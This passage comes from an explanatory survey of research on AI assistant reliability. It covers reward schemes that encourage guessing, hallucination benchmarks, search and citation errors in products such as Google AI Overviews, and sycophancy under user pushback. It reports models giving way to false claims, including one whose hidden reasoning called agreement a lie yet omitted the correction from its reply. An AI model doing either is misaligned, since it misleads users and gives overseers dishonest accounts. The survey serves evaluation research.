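| Abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward made Llama more accurate but also raised its share of wrong answers, because the model stopped abstaining. Compared with that version, the other reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds but lowered accuracy by nearly six points. Qwen's accuracy fell further, from 28.6% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%. Both models are far smaller than the ones behind popular assistants, so the exact trade-off may not carry over. The experiment does show that the reward alone can cause guessing, since nothing else differed.

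Rewarding abstention can also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) examined the same +1, 0, −1 reward and found that models could start doing this early in training and never recover. When a group of replies contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average. Once every reply to a question is an abstention, all the replies score the same and the model stops learning from that question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers therefore need to tune the reward, and the best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

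Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. They tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and a remedy for hallucination. In this remedy, the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy cut Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With one point deducted for each error, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.21. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy helped all four models at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

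The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy. Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently doesn't make it good at judging its chances of being right.

### How one error leads to others

SimpleQA questions stand alone, but in a conversation the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so it can base later answers on an earlier false statement. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three replies.

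The instructions require the assistant to cite a source for its factual claims. A grader then looks for the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks that the source exists and supports the claim. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three areas and checked up to five claims per reply. For programming, they checked whole replies for invented packages, functions or installation commands.

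| Share with a hallucination | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal claims | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research claims | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical claims | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming replies | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

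These rates are far higher than those for ordinary use, partly because the test is strict. A claim fails if its source supports only part of it, and even a true claim fails if the cited source doesn't contain it. Two human checkers reviewed about 120 claims, which is only a small sample. The grader agreed with them on 97.0% of judgements about whether a source was correct and 87.9% of judgements about its content. Search lowered the average rate for both models, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 Thinking with legal questions or Opus with programming.

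In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three replies. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted how many false references from the first reply reappeared in later ones. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), GPT-5.2 Thinking 19 of 152, Opus 10 of 256, and DeepSeek's reasoning model 16 of 433 (just under 4%).

Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own mistakes. The repeated references fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because a model might produce the same false reference again even without access to its earlier reply. Deleting the reference from the conversation before asking the next question would separate the two explanations. Most false references didn't recur, so repetition can explain only some of the later errors. The follow-up questions may also matter, since the model that writes them is given the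 false references and can ask for more detail about them. In programming the trend was the opposite, as conversations began with broad requests and narrowed to specific fixes, which left less room for invention.

In a separate experiment, the same team asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents a painting that doesn't exist. Models usually guessed about the real items and were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a few traces of a real item in the training data prompt models to guess. If so, assistants are least reliable on subjects that rarely appear in their training data, rather than on those absent from it.

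### Objections and unexplained errors

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination is built into the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, rather than caused mainly by incentives. A transformer always produces a next word, and its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than facts about the world. They conclude that it has no basis for deciding when to abstain. Their remedy is an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares claims with a structured database and forces the system to abstain when a claim fails the check.

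A transformer must always produce words, but "I don't know" is also a series of words, and a model can learn when to use it. GPT-5-mini was right far more often on the questions it answered than on those it declined, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has no basis for abstaining. The Licensing Oracle shows that a checker can work where a trustworthy database covers the question, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

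*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues both that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination and that the way models are scored makes it worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain. Much of this disagreement depends on whether an assistant must answer every question, in which case it will sometimes be wrong, or can avoid errors by declining to answer some.

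A more serious gap concerns errors a model makes when it already has the information it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In 500 everyday choices of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

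The same team also wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each description fits both people except for one fact that rules out one of them. Between 2.5% and 37.2% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. A penalty for errors wouldn't explain these mistakes, because the right answer was available and would have earned full marks under any scoring rule.

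Hu and colleagues argue that common associations, such as short distances with walking, outweigh the detail that matters. The experiments are better evidence for this than their mathematical model, which assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidate answers and so describes the failure more than it explains it.

The scoring theory also doesn't explain why a model invents quotations from a document the user has supplied, or why it abandons a right answer when the user objects. In both cases the model could have earned the point without guessing.

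### Have developers changed their scoring?

Some developers now penalize wrong answers, at least in the results they publish. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under this scoring, guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence, which is a sensible threshold for trivia but low for drug doses. The AA-Omniscience benchmark also subtracts points for errors. But most of the tests that developers use to advertise their models still count only right answers. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, for example, gave SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result, although SimpleQA's creators hadn't intended that use.

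Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a drawback, because real users rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be. A model could learn to be careful when a test states the penalty for a wrong answer and still guess when a patient asks about a symptom.

Published scores also don't show what a developer rewards in training, but the models' behaviour suggests that practice varies. SimpleQA results show that OpenAI had made its small models more cautious by August 2025. Yet its much larger GPT-5.5 guessed at most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 models rarely did.

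## Why do assistants that can search the web still get current facts wrong?

Web search lets an assistant answer questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and it works well on clearly worded questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six assistants on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each question was about a detail in that day's BBC reporting. With search on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. With search off, models answered only 51–61% of the questions about US and Canadian news correctly, where random guessing would score 20%.

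The answer options made the test easier. When the team removed them from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong multiple-choice answers by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search brought back nothing useful |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | A page on the same topic gave different details |
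| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information, but its reply could not be scored |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model preferred its own reasoning to the page |
| Wrong entity | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, group or place |
| Misreading | 3.3% | The model had the right page and took the wrong answer from it |
| Wrong time | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave old information |
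| Lost qualifier | 1.5% | The model dropped a word such as "proposed" |

In more than 70% of these errors, the assistant never retrieved the right page. This figure is approximate because all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors.

### Outdated answers and denials

When an event happens after a model's knowledge cutoff, much of the training data may imply that it never happened. If a prime minister left office after the cutoff, thousands of training documents name him as prime minister and none names his successor. The model's confidence in the old answer is therefore high, so training it to abstain when its confidence is low won't prevent this error.

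A language model also has no clock, so unless the system prompt, the user or a search result supplies the date, it has to infer the date from training data that stops in the past. It may then treat a true report of a later event as a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the date in their questions.

Search doesn't always correct the outdated answer. In late 2025 a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary that draws on search results and appears above them, read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Just below it was a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death, according to The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*.

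In other cases it is less clear whether the assistant searched. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News* reports that several assistants still named Francis as pope soon after Pope Leo's election in 2025. Copilot's reply also mentioned that Francis was dead, so it probably retrieved a recent page. In 2026 Grok told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Full Fact doesn't state whether search was on, but Grok cited newly published articles in other answers, so it could search at least some of the time.

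Assistants also make less dramatic errors about rates, rules and version numbers that change regularly. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* tested 15 systems in German and English. When asked for the current version of Android, ten systems gave an outdated answer in German and eight did in English. ChatGPT gave the current German tax rate on restaurant meals (7%) when asked in German, but the old rate (19%) when asked in English.

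Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of a new benchmark, found the same weakness in questions about British public life. Full Fact staff asked leading assistants 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but assistants sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy.

### Deciding whether to search

Some models search the web far more often than others. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

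A developer's instructions explain only part of the difference in how often models search. OpenAI's older o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those written for GPT-5.3, which is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3 searched for.

Searching didn't reliably produce better answers. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3 chose to search, a grader scored its factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 with search switched off. Claude scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). The grader came within one point of human raters only 67–77% of the time, so Claude's small drop is weak evidence that search made it less accurate.

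Models scored highest on prompts where they chose not to search. Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that models are good at judging when they can answer without searching. But those prompts may have been easier, and the team didn't test whether searching would have improved the answers.

A model can also indicate that it lacks information and still not search for it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026) describes a model that often chose "not enough information" without using its search tool. On questions that required outside information, GPT-5 mini and Grok were right 84–86% of the time when they searched.

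The opposite error is to search for an answer that doesn't exist. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. Something similar happened in public products. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tests assistants on false claims circulating online. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of replies that declined to answer fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

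The share of replies that rejected the claim rose from 51% to 65%. The assistants refused less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also changed their models to decline fewer questions, so search wasn't the only cause.

### Choosing a query and ranking the results

An assistant has to turn a conversation into a short search query. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. If the shortened query loses a date or a place, the search engine may return pages about a different event. Such errors are hard to count because "retrieval failure" in the table above covers both poor queries and cases where the search engine has no suitable page.

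A user's mistake can also carry over into the search. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in real news stories and asked models about the altered versions. For example, they asked for a figure "according to the Heritage Foundation" that had come from a different organisation. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% on ordinary questions to 19% on these, and Grok 4's from 96% to 70%. The team suggests that models look for material that fits the user's version. But a model could also search well and adopt the false detail only when it writes the answer, so these results don't show that the search query caused the errors.

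The search engine then determines which pages the model sees. One model was asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. It found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12% and answered 10%. The question was based on a BBC Hindi article that gave 7%, so Suzgun and colleagues scored the answer as wrong, although it matched the page the model had found. Some of the errors they call source divergence are therefore disagreements between sources rather than plain falsehoods.

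This substitution helps explain why accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five BBC services. Assistants answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The team sent all its questions from US servers, which may have made English pages more prominent than they would be for a user in Delhi.

Each company's search engine also favours different sites. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. Legal restrictions also affect which sites assistants cite. The BBC, for example, tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles without permission. In the Stanford-led test of news questions, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, and Claude never cited it.

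Anyone can publish a page for an assistant to find. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a blog post claiming he had won a made-up hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. A day later, Google presented the claim as fact, The New York Times reports. Governments can plant false claims too. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net as the source for a false claim that eight million people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, according to NewsGuard. The site belongs to a network of fake news outlets reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

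Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database of evidence currently the most promising way to improve automated fact-checking.

### Reading, citing and summarising

A model can find the right page and still misread it. Google's AI Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated there was no record of his induction. A model can also overlook a page's age. An assistant told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article that was nearly 20 years old.

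An assistant can attribute a claim to a source that never made it. When asked in July 2026 whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI replied that the claim came from the magazine *Le Point*. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains that *Le Point* had published no such story. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding.

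More often, the cited pages don't contain the claim. Amani and colleagues split search-based answers into separate claims and found that at least 15–20% had no support in any page the search returned. In ChatGPT's answers, the unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. Another 14–53% of claims, depending on the product, were supported only by pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite. Those claims may well be true, but readers can't check them by following the links.

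The model can also introduce errors when it writes its summary. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. Summaries can also leave out essential details. In Full Fact's benchmark, several assistants presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

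### How accurate are Google's AI Overviews?

The AI startup Oumi ran the best-known test of Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It entered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google Search and found that 85% of overviews gave the right answer in October 2025. By February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model to Gemini 3, 91% did.

According to Oumi's analysis, Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers. This assumes that every search produces an overview, but Google shows them for only some searches. It also assumes that every search is as hard as a SimpleQA question, and those are deliberately difficult.

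Sourcing was a much more common problem than wrong answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports detailed results for the 1,609 overviews from February that Oumi could fully assess:

- 9% gave a wrong answer.
- 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support.
- 39% gave the right answer and had support for every claim.

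Oumi checked whether the answer to each question was true, but it checked the rest of each overview only for support in the sources. The 52% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of all overviews contained a falsehood. Oumi's checking model also had only the passages Google linked to, and Google may have used other text.

*Does the Citation Matter* (2026), a study of medical overviews, compared the public version of Oumi's checker with human coders. In 16 of their 19 disagreements, the coders found support that the checker had missed, which is another reason to treat the checker's results with caution. Oumi, however, used a newer version and reported few mistakes in a hand check of 25 overviews. Unsupported claims can still be serious. One medical overview told a user to keep a child awake, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

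The New York Times also reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3. Webb's figures show that these are percentages of all overviews, and that among correct overviews the share rose from about 42% to about 60%. The comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could recover the text and citations both times, so the trend is less certain than the 91% accuracy figure.

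*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine claims lacked support, compared with a third in Oumi's test. According to NPR, most of the unsupported claims in that study had no citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. Oumi's questions were unusually hard and its checker was strict, which may explain much of the gap.

The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Google objected to Oumi's use of "one AI to grade another" on SimpleQA, a test Google said was full of errors. Google also argued that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of the test are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. That answers the complaint about errors, but not the one about whether the questions reflect what people search for.

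### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, is one of the largest international studies of assistants' answers about news and current affairs. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

The most widely reported finding was that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, a figure that combines several faults. According to the EBU, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 14% were missing context.

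At least 25% of all answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem. That is more than half of the 45% that had a significant issue of any kind. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, but this was mainly because of poor sourcing and doesn't mean that it got facts wrong twice as often.

An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers. Factual errors appeared in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content, according to Tech.co's *Study*. The EBU reported some improvement between the BBC's two rounds of testing.

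A 2026 study by the company Forum AI found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). At least three in five of the failed answers therefore had no factual errors.

### Full Fact's test before and after publication

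Full Fact's 2026 audit tested whether published corrections reach assistants. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing the fact check, then again once it was online. Full Fact's August analysis listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after.

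Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. A single entry can also cover several models, such as the four that accepted as real an AI-generated picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission.

Publication often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself afterwards. But five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. In the sixth, Grok corrected a false quotation from Mamdani but falsely added that he wasn't New York's mayor.

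OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API, a connection meant for software developers, instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product. It also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures or videos. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video, and a model that can't open the image behind a link may be guessing from the words around it.

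Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered before publication. An earlier Full Fact investigation, *Fact check*, also found such errors in Google Lens, a consumer tool for searching with images, which gave false AI overviews about misleading videos.

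### Do auditors choose questions that are likely to fail?

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six assistants with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, then put all 30 to the assistants. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

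Google is right that such a test can't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers. Full Fact's audit has the same limitation, since it covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate. But NPR also ran the same questions through search engines, and that comparison doesn't depend on the questions being typical. Assistants rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than the first page of search links, which in turn failed less often than the AI summaries on search pages.

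Other tests don't seek out questions about false claims. In September 2025 the consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, and reported "far too many inaccuracies". Suzgun and colleagues generated their main questions automatically from each day's news, without selecting for false or disputed stories. With search on, GPT-5 still got about one in seven of these multiple-choice questions wrong.

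## Why do assistants give way to users who are wrong?

An assistant can answer correctly and still leave the user misinformed, because it may drop the answer as soon as the user objects. Researchers offer two main explanations: training can reward agreement with the user, or the model can give the user's claim too much weight as evidence.

### How training can reward agreement

Reward models learn from people's choices between replies, and people sometimes choose an agreeable reply over a correct one. Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and raters compare a reply containing an invented reason with one that corrects the mistake. If enough raters prefer the invented reason, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then makes the assistant agree more often.

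The classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them across several kinds of task. In the human preference data it analysed, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one, and optimising replies for a reward model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

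Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a model much more agreeable. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time. The usual way of fitting a reward model turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that fully optimises the reward multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.20/β). A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 23% of the time afterwards if β is 1, but 65% of the time if β is 0.1.

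Preference training can make an assistant more or less sycophantic, depending on what raters reward. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that optimisation amplifies agreement whenever the learned reward favours agreeing replies over correcting ones. This kind of training made the assistant more sycophantic in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. By the same reasoning, if raters reward corrections, training makes the model agree less.

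### When sycophancy appears during training

Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because models already defer to users before it begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of small open models. Some were saved before any fine-tuning, some after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates ideal replies, and some after preference training as well. The models are about two years old, but developers of current commercial assistants don't publish the intermediate checkpoints needed for this comparison.

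The team asked each model multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an added line such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. Even the base models shifted towards the suggested answer, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Trust doesn't explain the whole effect, because a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

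The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. Perhaps the cause is that the sample conversations used for fine-tuning contain many assistants that apologise and correct themselves, but Yao and colleagues didn't test which training examples were responsible.

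Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced more models, examining 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, and found that models often start giving way even earlier. In their test, a user describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asks whether it was wrong. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then disagrees with it.

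In most of these training histories, models already gave way to users before supervised fine-tuning or preference training. When a user stated the opposite opinion, OLMo 3 7B's chance of a reversal rose by 24 percentage points before a late phase of pretraining and by 59 points after it. During that phase, its developers added examples of instructions and replies. For Apertus 8B, the effect grew during supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 training histories, the stages after pretraining together typically changed the effect by only about 11 points, up or down.

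The two studies differ on whether base models give way to objections, and their methods may explain much of the difference. Yao and colleagues tested whether models gave up their own correct answers, while Huang and Cai tested verdicts the researchers had supplied. A model may abandon a supplied verdict more readily because it would not have chosen it. Some newer base models were also pretrained partly on instruction data, so they aren't purely models of ordinary text.

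Later training has a much clearer effect on which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai predicted which questions the released Tülu 3 8B would give way on. Using results from its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using results from a different model built on the same base removed 19%. A company that builds an assistant on an open base model therefore can't rely on tests of another assistant with the same base.

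### What a flip rate leaves out

The usual test is to ask an assistant a question, object to its answer and count how often the answer changes, which gives the flip rate. In this invented example, two assistants each answer 100 questions and have the same flip rate.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the objection | 80 | 80 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 2 | 16 |
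| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Right after the objection | 64 | 92 |

Assistant A gives way to mistaken users, while Assistant B mostly responds to objections by checking its work. Reporting how often each assistant abandons a correct answer separately from how often it corrects a wrong one would show the difference.

Some of the answers a model changes after an objection would have changed anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Huang and Zhang measure how often this happens by replaying each conversation without the objection and asking the model to restate its answer. On the deeper problems in their arithmetic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without any objection. All of those changes would count as sycophancy in an ordinary flip rate.

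The wording of the objection also matters. Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models, most of them from 2026, on 240 moral scenarios. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini reversed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user mildly disputed the answer without stating an opinion, the increase was 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with an increase of 13.1 points for the stated opinion and 21.7 for the mild objection. The models' ranking on one kind of objection barely predicted their ranking on the other. Huang and Zhang didn't treat either verdict as correct, so their results show how easily a model changes its verdict, not how often it becomes wrong.

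A model can also have a low flip rate just because it gives its own answers very high probabilities. Yao and colleagues compare a model's *lead*, how far its own answer is ahead of the user's suggestion, with the *push*, how much the suggestion reduces that lead. They measure both in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If a model gives its own answer 95% and the alternative 5%, its lead is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. At 70% and 30%, the lead is 0.85. The same push of 2 would flip the second answer but not the first.

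Post-training made the models' leads between two and twenty times larger, without a matching rise in accuracy. The models therefore changed their answers less often when the suggestion came with the question, even where the suggestion's influence was as strong as before. The larger leads also made them less likely to abandon wrong answers when given valid corrections.

A large lead protected a correct answer much less when the user proposed a wrong alternative after the model had answered. In models trained beyond the base stage, "I think the answer is B" flipped 12–52% of correct answers when it came with the question and 61–100% when the user sent it as a reply.

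An opposing opinion can sway a model far more on difficult judgements than the average effect suggests. Huang and Zhang found that one raised Claude Sonnet 5's reversal rate by 25.5 percentage points across all the moral scenarios tested, but by 91.7 points on the ten where the model's own verdicts were most evenly split.

### What happens when the user keeps arguing

Many tests stop after one objection, but *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 25 exchanges. A second language model plays a confident but mistaken user and answers each reply with a new one-sentence argument. A third model judges the replies and ends the test when the assistant asserts the user's false claim as generally true. The test continues if the assistant only softens its correct answer.

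The team tested four commercial models that were current in mid-2026, using 100 questions with a false factual premise and 100 advice requests that assumed a stereotype. The table gives the cumulative share of conversations that ended with the assistant accepting the false claim or stereotype.

| Model | False premise, 5 exchanges | False premise, 25 exchanges | Stereotype, 5 exchanges | Stereotype, 25 exchanges |
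|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-premise figures include a few questions that the model never answered correctly. Leaving those out changes little. GPT-5.6 Terra abandoned 63 of 98 correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 91 of 94. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better because developers specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to defend facts.

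The judge may have inflated the 25-exchange figures. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Because a single verdict of collapse ends the test, false alarms add up over a long conversation. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of sound replies, about 22% of conversations in which the assistant never gave way would count as failures by the 25th reply. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge and the simulated user as well as one of the assistants tested, so its own result needs particular caution.

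Assistants give way much more often when a user adapts their arguments than when the user follows a fixed script. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way within five exchanges on 50% of the false-premise questions when the simulated user adapted, compared with 20% when the user followed an older test's script. The 25-exchange figures show the effect of persistent pressure, not how often assistants give way in ordinary use, because few real users would argue 24 times about a question such as how traffic lights detect cars.

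The traffic-light conversation also shows that a model can give way while its reasoning still contains the right answer. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but in the twelfth exchange it accepted the user's claim that they weigh cars. In its working text, it called agreement a lie and planned a corrective note, which it left out of the reply. The correct position still appeared in the working text in 50–89% of the collapses that the team could examine, depending on the model and type of question. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models chose to please the user, but the working text doesn't establish why the final replies left out the correct position.

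### Which answers hold up

Claude Sonnet 5 did far better in the study by Yang and colleagues, which tested eight models from different companies with reasoning switched off. Each user pushed a wrong answer or a contested position three times, using prepared wording. On common facts and simple clinical facts, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations.

Models gave way more often when the user's claim was harder to check. They did so in 6.4% of conversations about logic puzzles where a single clue ruled out the user's answer, and in 29.7% of those about puzzles where ruling it out required combining at least four clues. On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the problem and 35.5% when they couldn't. Most of the harder puzzles on which models gave way were therefore ones they couldn't reliably solve.

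When Yang and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to maximum reasoning, neither adopted the user's wrong answer on any puzzle or system of equations. Both models could now solve almost all the harder puzzles. Reasoning helped less on questions with no right answer. With reasoning off, the eight models endorsed a user's preferred personal choice in 77.0% of conversations. At maximum reasoning, Claude's rate on these questions fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed near 90%.

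The gap between 1.3% and SPINE's much higher rates probably comes from differences in the questions and in how the users argued. Yang and colleagues used facts that a model could check in one step, and their users repeated a fixed claim. SPINE used misconceptions, some about obscure mechanisms, and its simulated user made a new argument each time. SPINE also counted a collapse at any point, while Yang and colleagues looked only at the final reply. Counting a collapse in any reply after the first objection would have raised their overall rate from 13.2% to 16.5%.

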